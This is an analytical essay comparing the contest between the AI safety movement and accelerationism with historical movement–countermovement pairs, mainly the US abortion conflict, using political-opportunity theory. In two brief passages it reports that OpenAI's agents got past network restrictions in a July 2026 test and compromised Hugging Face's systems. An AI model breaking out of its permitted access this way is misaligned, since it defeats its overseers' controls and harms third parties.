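# Historical movement–countermovement pairs as analogies for the contest between AI safety and accelerationism

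## What is a countermovement, and who are the two sides in the AI contest?

A countermovement is an organised effort to oppose the aims of an existing movement. A movement is a sustained, organised effort by many people or groups to change policy or society. The two often form a lasting pair, because each side's gains give the other a reason to recruit, raise money and go to court.

A conflict of this kind has developed over artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, advocacy groups, funders and protesters who want AI development constrained because of severe risks, up to human extinction. Accelerationism is the view that companies should develop AI faster and under few legal limits, and the term also covers the coalition behind that view. Nobody knows how the contest between them will go, and campaigners look to precedents. In Transformer's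 late 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US says climate campaigning taught him not to trust industry, while the head of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British abolition of the slave trade. Irreplaceable's autumn 2026 campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, presents the group's protest as a successor to the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982. Such precedents help only if the sides in the AI contest match their historical counterparts, so it matters which side corresponds to which.

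### Terms

The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg define countermovements as networks of people and organisations that share many of the concerns of the movements they oppose, make rival claims on the state, and compete for the attention of the press and the public. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019) adopt this definition in *Environmental Countermovements* and add Richard Gale's 1986 observation that countermovements typically represent economic interests that the new movement directly threatens, and that elites often organise them. They also warn against attributing all opposition to economic interest, since many opponents of climate policy act from conviction.

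American environmentalism, for example, was a movement that won the Wilderness Act of 1964 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Sagebrush Rebellion of 1979 to 1983 was a countermovement to it, in which western ranchers and miners tried to return control of federal land to local economic groups.

A venue is a court, legislature, agency, state, ballot or international negotiation where officials, judges or voters decide policy. California became an important venue for AI in 2024, when its legislature passed a safety bill and Congress had passed nothing comparable. A front group presents itself as independent but was created or is directed by an interest it does not fully disclose. A well-known example is the National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm set up in 1993 with money from Philip Morris. Astroturf is paid or manufactured activity that its sponsors present as spontaneous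 public support, as when a lobbying firm pays callers to ring a senator's office and pose as worried constituents. An industry group that openly names its backers is neither a front group nor astroturf, however much it spends.

### The two camps

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares belonging to the safety camp to being a progressive or a conservative, since shared worries rather than formal membership hold the group together. Many members came through effective altruism, which began at Oxford as an attempt to make charity more rigorous and later turned to threats to humanity's survival. The camp also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, safety researchers at AI companies, staff in governments and think tanks, and protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI.

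These people do not all want the same thing. Advocates inside government have mostly pressed for testing and disclosure. PauseAI UK wants to halt development of the most capable ("frontier") models. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union, asks for a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. It also asks for legal liability for harm.

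Accelerationism has a founding doctrine, though many of its supporters ignore it. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* traces "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to a blogger who called himself Beff Jezos and whom *Forbes* later identified as the engineer Guillaume Verdon. Verdon starts from the second law of thermodynamics, by which energy in a closed system spreads out until it is useless. He adds a contested theory from the physicist Jeremy England, that the universe favours forms of matter, such as life, which speed up this process. E/acc concludes that the purpose of existence is to use ever more energy, that capitalism and then human-level AI are the means, and that delay would strand humanity on one fragile planet. The last steps do not follow from the physics, because the existence of a natural tendency is no reason to promote it.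 The investor Nick Davidov put the case to Dodds more plainly, saying that growth produces the resources to repair the harm it does.

The wider coalition is mostly plain in this sense. It includes venture capitalists, company executives and, since 2025, much of the US federal government. Marc Andreessen, one of the venture capitalists, has written that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

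### A short timeline

- **2022.** Verdon began sketching e/acc in the summer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.
- **2023.** In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Frazier judged a year later that the moratorium letter had won headlines and slowed nothing. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, with disclosure duties for developers. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Accelerationists called it an attack by "doomers", but a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that extinction risk had played little part.
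- **2024.** In September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.
- **2025.** President Trump rescinded Biden's order. In August investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates).
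- **2026.** Street protests grew in number. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves called for a slower pace, and in October activists held walkouts in dozens of American cities and campuses.

### Which side is the countermovement?

Accelerationism looks like the countermovement because it came second. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the people around him had been warning about AI for years before effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared in 2022. Its name is a pun on effective altruism, and Dodds found that its supporters cared far more about what they opposed than about agreeing on doctrine. Gale's economic test also points to accelerationism as the countermovement, because investors in AI companies would lose money in a pause.

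There is also a reasonable case that the safety camp is the countermovement. The companies were building AI before anyone protested against them, and safety advocates want to stop something already under way. Howard Community College's textbook chapter *Social Movements* defines a movement as an organised effort by a large number of people "to bring about or impede" change. If AI is the change, the safety camp is the side that impedes it. Andreessen makes the same point when he calls his critics Luddites.

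Safety advocates in this case have no movement to counter, because an industry that sells products is not yet an organised effort to change policy. In the tobacco case, the industry came first, then health campaigners who challenged it, then groups that organised to defend it. AI fits that order fairly well, with the companies first, the safety movement next and organised accelerationism last. On this reading, safety advocates oppose an established industry, but accelerationism is still the countermovement.

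The fit is imperfect because the AI industry and its critics grew up together. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought worries about extinction to a wide public, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The article quotes researcher Daniel Filan as saying that people would suspect something had gone wrong if worried climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies. None of the four historical movements helped found the industry or institution it fought.

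The roles also change with political power. In late 2023 safety advocates had an executive order to defend, and accelerationists were the challengers. Since 2025 accelerationists have had the White House on their side, and safety advocates have become the outside challengers. Some sociologists object to the movement–countermovement scheme for similar reasons. AISLF's *Mouvement/contre-mouvement*, a text from the association of French-speaking sociologists, reports their complaint that the scheme is mechanical, sequential and reactive because it assumes that one movement forms first and then produces its opponent.

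The choice of label still affects every comparison with the past. If accelerationism is the countermovement, safety advocates correspond to environmentalists, tobacco-control campaigners and the nuclear freeze movement, and accelerationism should lose energy when the threat of regulation fades. If the safety camp is the countermovement, the closest model is the campaign against legal abortion, which mobilised against a practice that was already spreading. Each advance by the industry should then bring the safety camp recruits, and repeated defeats in Congress need not weaken it. The same event, such as the veto of SB 1047, would therefore support opposite forecasts depending on the label.

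Accelerationism fits the label "countermovement" better than AI safety does, judging by the order in which the two sides emerged and by their interests. But the label doesn't indicate which side is stronger. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun-control and 29 gun-rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention, but gun-rights groups, which had steadier revenue, kept growing for longer. Money made them much less dependent on dramatic events. If the AI contest is similar, an accelerationist coalition backed by investors can last through quiet periods in which a protest group would run short of resources.

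### Is AI safety a movement at all?

In May 2024, Frazier wrote that the following months would show whether the safety community could mobilise popular support or was only a collection of people with vague concerns. About a year later, a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that no such movement yet existed. The writer saw possible beginnings of one: the Hollywood strikes of 2023, protests by Google workers against a Pentagon project, and the campaign after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams based on a facial-recognition match. But these were scattered, and each addressed a specific harm.

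The argument rests on five ingredients that Social Change Lab thinks decide whether a movement takes off. The first is a shared grievance, but in 2025 most users liked their chatbots. The second is a trigger event, as Chernobyl was for the anti-nuclear movement, and none had occurred. The other three are resources, political opportunity (such as allies in office), and leaders with a compelling story, and the article found all three weak or doubtful.

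Several of these conditions have since changed. Transformer reported that by spring 2026 an NBC News poll had found American voters' net view of AI to be worse than their view of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In July, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which could count as a trigger event. Irreplaceable launched in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

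Turnout has lagged behind all this. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen on 17 September, and KQED counted about the same outside OpenAI's office on 20 October, although the walkout that day reached 50 cities and campuses. Turnout in London has been higher. *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) put a march on 21 November in the hundreds, after one in February drew more than 300.

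Crowd size is not the only test of a movement, however. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, argues that protest is usually one of several tools used by leaders and groups already active in politics, and only sometimes a tool of outsiders. By that standard, the safety camp can count as a movement even though it has long preferred to work through laboratories, ministries and think tanks. It has stayed organised for years and now includes many groups, so it is a movement, though a small one. There is no evidence yet that it can bring out the public in large numbers.

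Accelerationism had the same problem in its early days. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who looked for allies in e/acc, told Dodds that he found memes and blog posts but no conferences, meetings or foundations. The super PACs have since given accelerationism an organisation, but not necessarily an independent constituency, meaning supporters who would stay active if corporate money were withdrawn.

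### A third camp

*The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper for a 2025 conference on AI ethics, divides the debate into three camps and compares one text from each: MIRI's statement of the extinction problem, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and, for critical scholars of AI, the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI wants global control over AI development, and Andreessen wants markets left alone. DAIR is concerned with surveillance, exploited labour and bias in systems already in use, and argues that affected communities have a right to refuse harmful technology altogether. From DAIR's position, the other two camps are both distractions. The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar complaint when he told Dodds that the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists was "a family dispute".

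One text per camp is weak evidence for how large groups think, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. But the protests of 2026 show that the division is real. Marchers in London carried placards about extinction, and those interviewed for Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* said they came because of it. The American walkouts had the word "freeze" and much else in common. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, the organisers talk about data centres, climate and jobs for programmers. In WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, students in Tallahassee were worried about surveillance.

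Safety advocates disagree about whether to welcome these allies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the safety cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with constituencies that have power of their own. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a broad coalition would drop extinction risk, the one concern that sets the movement apart, and use up its experts' credibility on poor policy. A 2025 poll by the group Seismic gives Leicht some support, since it placed existential risk last among the public's worries about AI. That ranking also explains why McCoy wants the coalition. These allies make historical comparison difficult because a two-sided model has no place for people who might march with the safety camp one year and settle for rules on data centres the next.

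### The four historical pairs

Supporters and opponents of legal abortion have fought for more than half a century through American courts, legislatures, elections and ballot measures. In the conflict over public land and natural resources, the Wise Use movement of the late 1980s and 1990s united ranchers, miners, loggers and property-rights activists against the environmental laws of the previous decades. Health campaigners sought to restrict smoking, and cigarette companies responded partly through groups that hid or played down their industry backing. In the early 1980s, the mass campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration replied with "peace through strength", the claim that only a stronger arsenal would get the Soviets to agree to terms.

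## What does countermovement theory predict?

Countermovement theory predicts that two opposed movements will keep each other active as long as both have something to lose and both can find officials, judges or voters willing to hear them. It does not predict which side will win. According to Vidomus (2011), *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech review of the field, sociologists took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to the reform movements of the previous years intensified. Much of the later work starts from a 1996 article by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*. The two returned to the subject in 2022 with a chapter, *Understanding Countermovements*, in a handbook on anti-environmentalism.

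### When a countermovement forms

Meyer and Staggenborg argue that countermovements tend to emerge when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some group, and political allies are available to the opposition.

A movement's success matters because opponents have no reason to spend time and money stopping one that is getting nowhere. A threat to interests creates a group of people with something to lose, whether income, status or a way of life. Allies matter because organising takes a lot of effort and money, and is worthwhile only if somebody in office can act on the result.

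Accelerationism meets these conditions unevenly. Effective accelerationism appeared before the AI safety movement had won any law or large public victory, which is earlier than the theory predicts. The funded coalition fits much better. By the time the super PAC Leading the Future launched, safety advocates had won and then lost Biden's executive order, and had nearly gotten SB 1047 signed into law. Investors had money at stake, and the White House was friendly.

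The conditions are also far from sufficient. *Movement Emergence and Success*, a review written to help stimulate grassroots action on vaccine hesitancy, warns that sustained movements are extremely rare and difficult to start. Many groups with allies in office must have responded to a threatening reform by hiring a lobbyist instead of starting a movement.

### Why some governments produce more of these conflicts

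The central claim of the 1996 article is that conflicts between opposing movements become more common where governments enable challengers without satisfying them. Enabling a group means letting it sue, testify, demonstrate or collect signatures for a ballot measure, while satisfying it would mean giving it enough that it could stop campaigning.

*Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) reviews the older research on single movements that this idea builds on. In 1973 the political scientist Peter Eisinger asked why some American cities had extensive riots in the late 1960s and others did not. He found that riots were most likely in cities whose governments were open to citizen participation in some ways and closed in others. In 1978 Charles Tilly generalised this into a curve, with protest peaking somewhere between easy access to officials and thorough repression. When officials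 readily listen to a group, few of its members protest because they have easier ways to gain influence, and when officials repress it thoroughly, its members cannot organise at all.

Meyer and Staggenborg add a second challenger to this picture. Courts and committees that are open to a movement are also open to its opponents, and each side can undo part of what the other gains there. A government could in principle satisfy one determined group, but satisfying two that want opposite things is much harder.

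Meyer and Staggenborg expect countermovements to emerge and last more readily where authority is divided than where a single body decides. In the United States, the president, Congress, the courts and fifty states each hold some power over policy, so a defeat in one place is seldom final. As this would suggest, safety advocates turned to California when Congress passed nothing.

Highly organised movements need not draw large crowds, however. Meyer describes a 1995 comparison of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland by Hanspeter Kriesi and colleagues. Swiss movements mobilised by far the largest share of the population, but mostly through conventional participation and membership of organisations. French movements mobilised the smallest share, and their protests were the most confrontational and violent. Open institutions seem to draw people into politics while keeping many of them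 away from street protests. The low turnout at AI protests in San Francisco is therefore weaker evidence against a lasting contest than it looks.

### Events, venues and tactics

The remaining propositions concern how the two sides affect each other once both exist.

A critical event is a ruling, accident, law or election that changes what both sides can hope for or must fear. Such an event can divide the side that wins. Two years after the Supreme Court's 2022 Dobbs ruling ended the federal right to abortion, Staggenborg observed in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* that abortion's opponents had lost the goal that united them and begun to disagree about what to do next. The AI contest may have had a critical event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. An accident of this kind gives safety advocates an example to cite. According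 to the theory, it should also alarm accelerationists, who have to expect new rules.

A side that loses in one venue looks for another where its chances are better. Its opponent then has little choice but to follow, since staying away would concede the decision. The side that moves first has an advantage because it can pick a venue that suits its skills. Lawyers, for example, are much more useful in court than in a signature drive. Fighting in several venues at once is also expensive, which favours groups that can afford it.

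The theory also predicts that the two sides will copy each other's successful tactics, which is the hardest of its predictions to check. Meyer and Staggenborg (2008), in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, traced both sides' strategies using historical accounts and events reported in the *New York Times* from 1959 to 1996. They found that each side responded to the other's actions, but also to political opportunities they shared. If both sides go to court in the same year, one may be imitating the other, or both may have noticed a sympathetic judge. A movement may also respond with a different tactic, as when abortion-rights supporters answered Operation Rescue's clinic blockades in the late 1980s by defending clinics and escorting patients inside.

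AISLF reports a complaint that the theory treats a countermovement as a mere reaction. The finding that both sides assess the same political setting partly answers this, because an organised opponent judges for itself when to act and may move first.

### How each side recruits for the other

Mutual mobilisation keeps such a conflict going. When one side wins, the other feels threatened and gains recruits, while many of the winners' supporters think the job is done and relax. The losers then win something back, which frightens those supporters into returning.

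Staggenborg gives the clearest case. The Roe ruling of 1973, which legalised abortion throughout the United States, made it harder for abortion-rights groups to mobilise and easier for their opponents. The opponents' campaign to weaken the ruling then kept the abortion-rights movement from fading. She adds that a movement also needs victories to keep going, a condition that people who cite the mechanism often omit. People who join because they fear a loss stay only if they believe their effort could make a difference.

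Organisers understand this. After the Supreme Court's Casey ruling of 1992, which kept the right to abortion but allowed more restrictions, both sides announced that they had lost.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a group called Quiet Nights wants to ban flights at a town's small airport between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., and freight companies want to keep them.

In the first round the town council passes the ban. Quiet Nights has 2,000 members when it lobbies for the vote, and within a year half of them stop paying dues because they think they have won. The ban endangers 300 freight jobs, so workers and local firms form Open Runway and sign up 1,500 people.

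In the second round, Open Runway gives up on the council and goes to the state legislature, where the chair of the transport committee is sympathetic. The legislature exempts cargo planes from local bans. Residents start waking at three in the morning again, and Quiet Nights grows to 3,000 members.

In the third round, Quiet Nights sues. A judge rules that the state may exempt cargo planes but that the town may limit their number, which gives each group about half of what it wanted. Both groups tell their supporters that the ruling is a disaster, and both have their best year of fundraising.

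In the fourth round, Open Runway puts a measure on the ballot to abolish the limit and loses by two percentage points. The result is close enough that Open Runway begins planning another attempt. Quiet Nights, which never asked for the limit, keeps its office open to defend it.

Planes still fly at night, though fewer than before the first vote. There used to be one group of volunteers, and now there are two organisations with paid staff. No one intended this result, and at each step the losing side had a sensible reason to try again.

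Several things could stop the sequence. A national law might set the rules for every airport and forbid towns and states to add their own, leaving the losers with one venue instead of three. If they had no allies there, they might give up. The ballot measure might fail by forty points, leaving Open Runway's members with no hope of winning another. The freight companies might move to an airport outside town and take the jobs with them, or buy planes too quiet to wake residents. Finally, the companies might stop funding Open Runway, which would then survive only if it had an independent constituency, meaning members who cared enough to run it themselves.

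Each of these endings has a counterpart in the AI contest. A federal law that barred states from regulating AI would close state venues, although Congress and international negotiations would remain. A licensing scheme that both companies and moderate safety advocates could accept might satisfy enough people to shrink both camps. Safety advocates could also lose heart if they came to believe superintelligence was inevitable.

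The two groups in the airport example are more alike than real opponents usually are. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* criticises earlier theory for assuming this kind of rough symmetry. The assumption does not hold in gun politics, where one side has steadier revenue.

### A long fight and a blocked policy are different outcomes

People who ask whether the AI contest will "end in stalemate" may mean a durable contest, in which both sides stay organised for decades however policy changes, or a policy stalemate, in which neither side achieves its main policy aim for a long period.

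A contest can continue after one side wins its main aim, or end before either side does. The abortion conflict is a durable contest, even though Roe and Dobbs each gave one side its main aim by changing the law of the whole country. The airport contest would end without a winner if both groups ran out of money after the fourth round and closed. The limit on cargo planes might then stand for thirty years because no councillor wanted to reopen the subject, even though neither side had got what it wanted.

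Research on protest suggests that the conditions that bring people into a movement often differ from the conditions that let it change policy. In his earlier work on American campaigns against nuclear weapons, Meyer found that activists reached the largest audiences when government policy looked most hostile and the ordinary routes to influence seemed shut. At those times they were least likely to get what they asked for. When presidents embraced arms control and invited activists to the White House, visible protest was at its lowest. He reports a similar pattern among environmentalists and on both sides of the abortion conflict.

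A movement can also have influence without getting what it wants. Doug McAdam and Yang Su, in research that Meyer cites, found that protest against the Vietnam War led Congress to vote more often on whether to continue the war, but not to vote to stop it. In other cases a movement's only achievement is preventing something it feared, which wouldn't show up in a count of new laws.

Growth in the safety camp during 2026 is thus evidence about how long the contest may last, but very weak evidence about whether Congress will pass a pause. Inaction by Congress would favor accelerationists. They mainly want few legal limits, so if Congress passes nothing for ten years, they will have most of what they asked for, while companies go on building. A policy stalemate in the strict sense would look more like the airport case, with enough regulation to annoy accelerationists and too little to reassure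 people who fear extinction.

### Does "political opportunity" explain too much?

Much of this theory depends on the concept of political opportunity. Political opportunities are features of the political setting, such as allies in office or accessible courts, that make collective action more likely to succeed. *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper, 1999) argues that the concept fails under any definition.

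If opportunity means any chance for people to act together, then every movement must have had one, and the claim that movements arise from opportunities is true by definition and explains nothing. A narrower definition makes the claim testable. McAdam proposed four items: how open the political system is, how stable the alignments among elites are, whether a movement has elite allies, and how able and inclined the state is to repress it. But other contributors to the volume in which he published this list found it too short for their cases and added to it. One study of the American peace movement of the 1980s, which opposed intervention in Central America, even counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although that policy was the activists' grievance.

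Goodwin and Jasper make two further complaints. First, they say that opportunities matter only as people interpret them, so a list of facts about institutions leaves out the step where someone decides it is time to act. Second, they point out that theorists mostly tested the idea on groups seeking political rights, above all the labour and civil rights movements. Members of those movements faced regular repression and had to wait for it to ease, which middle-class people with full rights do not have to do. The second complaint matters for AI because the researchers, funders and think-tank staff of the safety camp were never waiting for permission to organise.

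The objection applies strongly to mutual mobilisation. Ramos (2008), in *Opportunity for Whom?*, notes that some researchers find more mobilisation when opportunities close and others find more when they open, which makes it difficult to say which of the two causes it. A theory that accepts both growth and decline after the same event hasn't predicted either. If the safety camp grows after a victory, for example, a theorist can say that success gave people hope, and if it shrinks, that the winners relaxed. If it grows after a defeat, the theorist can say that people joined because they felt threatened.

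Direct tests have given mixed results. In 2002 Goodwin had a large team of scholars review 100 book-length studies of movements, from the Huk rebellion in the Philippines to the Harlem Renaissance, and look for McAdam's four factors. At least one factor appeared in 59 of the studies. In a third or more of the cases where opportunity mattered, the relevant change was shrinking access to the political system, the opposite of the usual claim. Meyer points out that the exercise had serious flaws. Reviewers often disagreed about how to code a study, and some of the movements were artistic and made no political demands.

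Meyer also lists eleven studies that compare political opportunity with rival explanations. Five supported political opportunity, four went against it, and two had mixed results. This record is poor, and weaker than the count suggests, because two of the five favourable results, one for student groups and one for armed "Patriot" militias, depended on counting threat as a kind of opportunity. Goodwin and Jasper would call this stretching the concept to fit the case.

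Meyer does not dispute the diagnosis. In 1996 he and William Gamson warned that the concept of political opportunity was becoming a "sponge" that soaked up everything around a movement. Goodwin and Jasper quote the warning with approval, but observe that the same chapter defines opportunity about as broadly as anyone had. In his reply, Meyer keeps the theory broad but wants researchers to state exactly which outcome they are explaining, for which group, and by what process.

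Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, separately analysed protest, the founding of new organisations, and policy outcomes in the American civil rights movement. Their results changed considerably depending on which outcome they studied, how broadly they defined opportunity, and how they assumed opportunities lead to action. They also distinguish a political system's general openness from its openness on one issue. For example, the decline of lynching made it safer for Black Americans to organise, but probably did not affect other movements of the time. They ask researchers to be more explicit about their definitions, but not necessarily to use the same ones.

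This is a partial answer. It lets researchers explain why earlier studies disagreed, but they can still make almost any case fit if they choose the outcome, the group and the definition of opportunity afterwards. The answer is convincing only where they commit to some of these choices in advance.

Meyer proposes that the effect of political openings on protest depends on who is organising. Marginal groups need an opening before they can mobilise, while well-established groups, such as the largely middle-class environmental and peace movements, take to the streets only after being shut out of ordinary politics. The safety camp has contacts in laboratories and ministries, so it belongs with the well-established groups. If Meyer is right, its members will protest more when officials stop listening and less when officials invite them back.

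Events so far are consistent with this. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in 2025, and street protests grew in 2026. But by then voters had also come to dislike AI, and a serious accident had occurred, so we can't tell from the timing which of these brought people out. A better test would come if a more sympathetic president took office while public worry stayed high. Meyer's account implies that the marches would then shrink as safety advocates went back to meetings and committee hearings. If the marches grew instead, at least this version of the theory would be wrong about AI.

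## Why has the abortion conflict lasted so long, and does AI share the causes?

The American conflict over abortion has lasted since the 1960s because every defeat left the losing side with committed supporters and another venue to try. The AI contest also has many venues, and activists on both sides hold strong moral views. But it has fewer large organisations like the churches, which existed for other reasons and sustained the abortion movements through their bad years, and voters have only begun to divide over AI by party.

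In the abortion case the movement is the campaign for legal abortion, and the countermovement is the campaign against it.

### From state reforms to the ballot

In the early 1960s almost every state banned abortion unless the woman's life was in danger. The campaign to change this had no strong organisations. Staggenborg describes it as a loose alliance of doctors, lawyers, ministers, family planners, civil libertarians and feminists, who lobbied, sued, demonstrated and referred women to people willing to perform abortions. In Chicago a feminist group known as Jane performed abortions itself. Several states loosened their laws, and in 1970 the first freestanding abortion clinic opened in New York. Alarmed opponents began to organise, largely through the Catholic Church.

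The Supreme Court's Roe ruling of January 1973 gave the abortion-rights movement its main aim nationwide. Opponents then mobilised, and because no higher court could overrule the justices, they asked Congress for a constitutional amendment banning abortion. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, and this one never got through Congress. Opponents won a smaller victory there with the Hyde Amendment of 1976, which stopped federal money from paying for most abortions and made them unaffordable for many poor women, though still legal. Abortion-rights groups now had to fight for funding and resist new restrictions in the states. NARAL, the best known of them, hired professional staff and became better at lobbying and going to court.

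Abortion-rights groups won again in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down most state and local restrictions. Opponents protested outside clinics, and some murdered doctors and clinic staff. Both sides also fought over Supreme Court nominations, and in 1987 abortion-rights and civil rights groups together defeated the nomination of Robert Bork, who opposed abortion. Two years later, abortion opponents won in Webster, a ruling that allowed important restrictions and seemed to encourage more challenges to Roe. State legislators could now pass laws that would have been hopeless before, and abortion-rights supporters had to face the possibility that Roe would be overturned.

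The 1992 Casey ruling gave neither side what it wanted. It kept the right to abortion but let states impose rules such as a 24-hour waiting period, so long as they put no "undue burden" on women. Both sides "eagerly declared themselves the losers", in Staggenborg's words. Both had grounds for the claim, because opponents had hoped the Court would overturn Roe and abortion-rights groups faced new restrictions. State legislatures became the main venue, although demonstrations continued. More than a million people joined an abortion-rights march in Washington in 2004.

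President Trump then appointed three justices who opposed abortion. Legislators in several states passed bans from about six weeks of pregnancy, hoping to give the new Court a reason to overturn Roe. The bans also drew young women into the abortion-rights movement, and some of them defended clinics and posted videos of the confrontations. In June 2022 the Dobbs ruling ended the federal right to abortion, which had been the opponents' main aim for 49 years. This time the abortion-rights side mobilised, and many observers credited it with the Democrats' strong showing in that November's elections.

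Dobbs sent the issue to the states, where abortion-rights groups turned to ballot measures, which they had seldom needed before. Voters in Kansas and Kentucky rejected anti-abortion amendments to their constitutions, and voters in Ohio, Arizona and Missouri added protections to theirs. In Ohio, campaigners knocked on 200,000 doors and made more than 700,000 phone calls. The essay *Lawyers on the Post-Dobbs Landscape* finds that such campaigns have succeeded in most of the states that tried them. Some states, including Texas, do not let citizens petition for a constitutional amendment. The essay also describes how hard the change was for lawyers, who had spent half a century learning to argue appeals and now needed to know about polling, fundraising and door-knocking.

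Ballot measures also caused new disputes within the abortion-rights movement. In Missouri, advocates submitted eleven versions of an amendment, then disagreed over whether to protect abortion only until a fetus could survive outside the womb, as Roe had done, or without any limit. In Arkansas and South Dakota, Planned Parenthood withheld its support from measures that it thought protected too little. According to the essay, a ballot victory in a conservative state will probably start a longer fight, since officials who opposed the measure remain in office.

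### Did the Supreme Court cause the conflict?

One popular explanation is that Roe prolonged the conflict. Critics of the ruling say that judges imposed an answer before the public was ready, and that the abortion-rights movement's gains would have been safer if it had won them in legislatures. If they are right, the abortion conflict is a poor guide to AI, where nothing like Roe has happened.

*Movement Litigation and Unilateral Disarmament* (2015) argues that this explanation overlooks the other side's lawyers. If a movement stays out of court, its opponents can still sue, and then they choose the cases and the terms of the argument. The article relies on a thought experiment, based on the histories of abortion and assisted dying, about what would have happened without the movement's lawsuits. A thought experiment cannot settle the matter, but there is direct evidence that a victory in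 a legislature had produced both an organised opposition and a lawsuit before Roe. In 1971 Robert Byrn, a law professor, went to court as the guardian of fetuses awaiting abortion in New York to try to overturn the liberal law that the state's legislature had passed the year before. He lost in 1972.

Roe surely enlarged the conflict and made it national. But the New York case suggests that safety advocates can't avoid a countermovement by winning through elected legislators. California's SB 1047 was an ordinary bill, and the governor vetoed it, but AI investors still put together a large political fund within a year.

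### How each side chose its strategy

A movement has no head office that decides its strategy, so Meyer and Staggenborg inferred strategy from what activists did in their 2008 study of *New York Times* reports. They separated it into three choices: the arena in which activists acted, the tactic they used, and the demand they made. The pattern of these choices over time shows the movement's strategy, whether or not anyone planned it.

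The choices of arena, tactic and demand help explain how abortion opponents survived the failure of their proposed constitutional amendment. They stayed in Congress but reduced their demand with the Hyde Amendment, then changed both arena and tactic with clinic blockades. A movement that can vary one of these choices without giving up the others has many ways to continue after a defeat.

Newspapers are an imperfect record of all this because, as Shames (2005) objects in a conference paper on how Roe changed interest groups, they can't cover every event and often distort the importance of those they do cover. Shames was criticising the use of press mentions to measure social change, which is harder to observe than a march. *All the movements fit to print* (2009) is somewhat reassuring. It examined *New York Times* coverage of more than 1,200 movement organisations across the twentieth century,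 and found that broad groups of organisations got coverage closely in line with their size and disruptiveness. That supports using the *Times* to follow two large movements over decades. It offers less support for using the *Times* to track quiet lobbying in a state capital, so the study has probably undercounted the kind of work that mattered most after Casey. The study also ends in 1996, 26 years before Dobbs.

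### Do people define themselves by their view of AI?

Many people on each side of the abortion conflict regard their position as part of who they are. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child can't accept halving the number of abortions as a fair settlement, and someone who believes that a ban takes away a woman's control over her body can't accept a waiting period as a reasonable compromise. Such people will campaign without pay and continue after losing a vote.

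Committed activists in the AI contest feel as strongly as abortion activists do. Some safety advocates think everyone may die, and Andreessen compares delay to murder. The public feels less strongly. A Politico poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If they believed this the way abortion activists believe their own claims, they would presumably put AI ahead of almost everything else. Yet Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 21% of Americans placed AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, against 61% for inflation and the cost of living. But the share choosing AI had tripled since December 2025.

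Opinions about AI are also still changing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys, one in February and March and one in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both. Opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes rose from 49% to 61%. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.55 on this question and 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the movement is ordinary survey error, but these don't look like answers from two settled camps.

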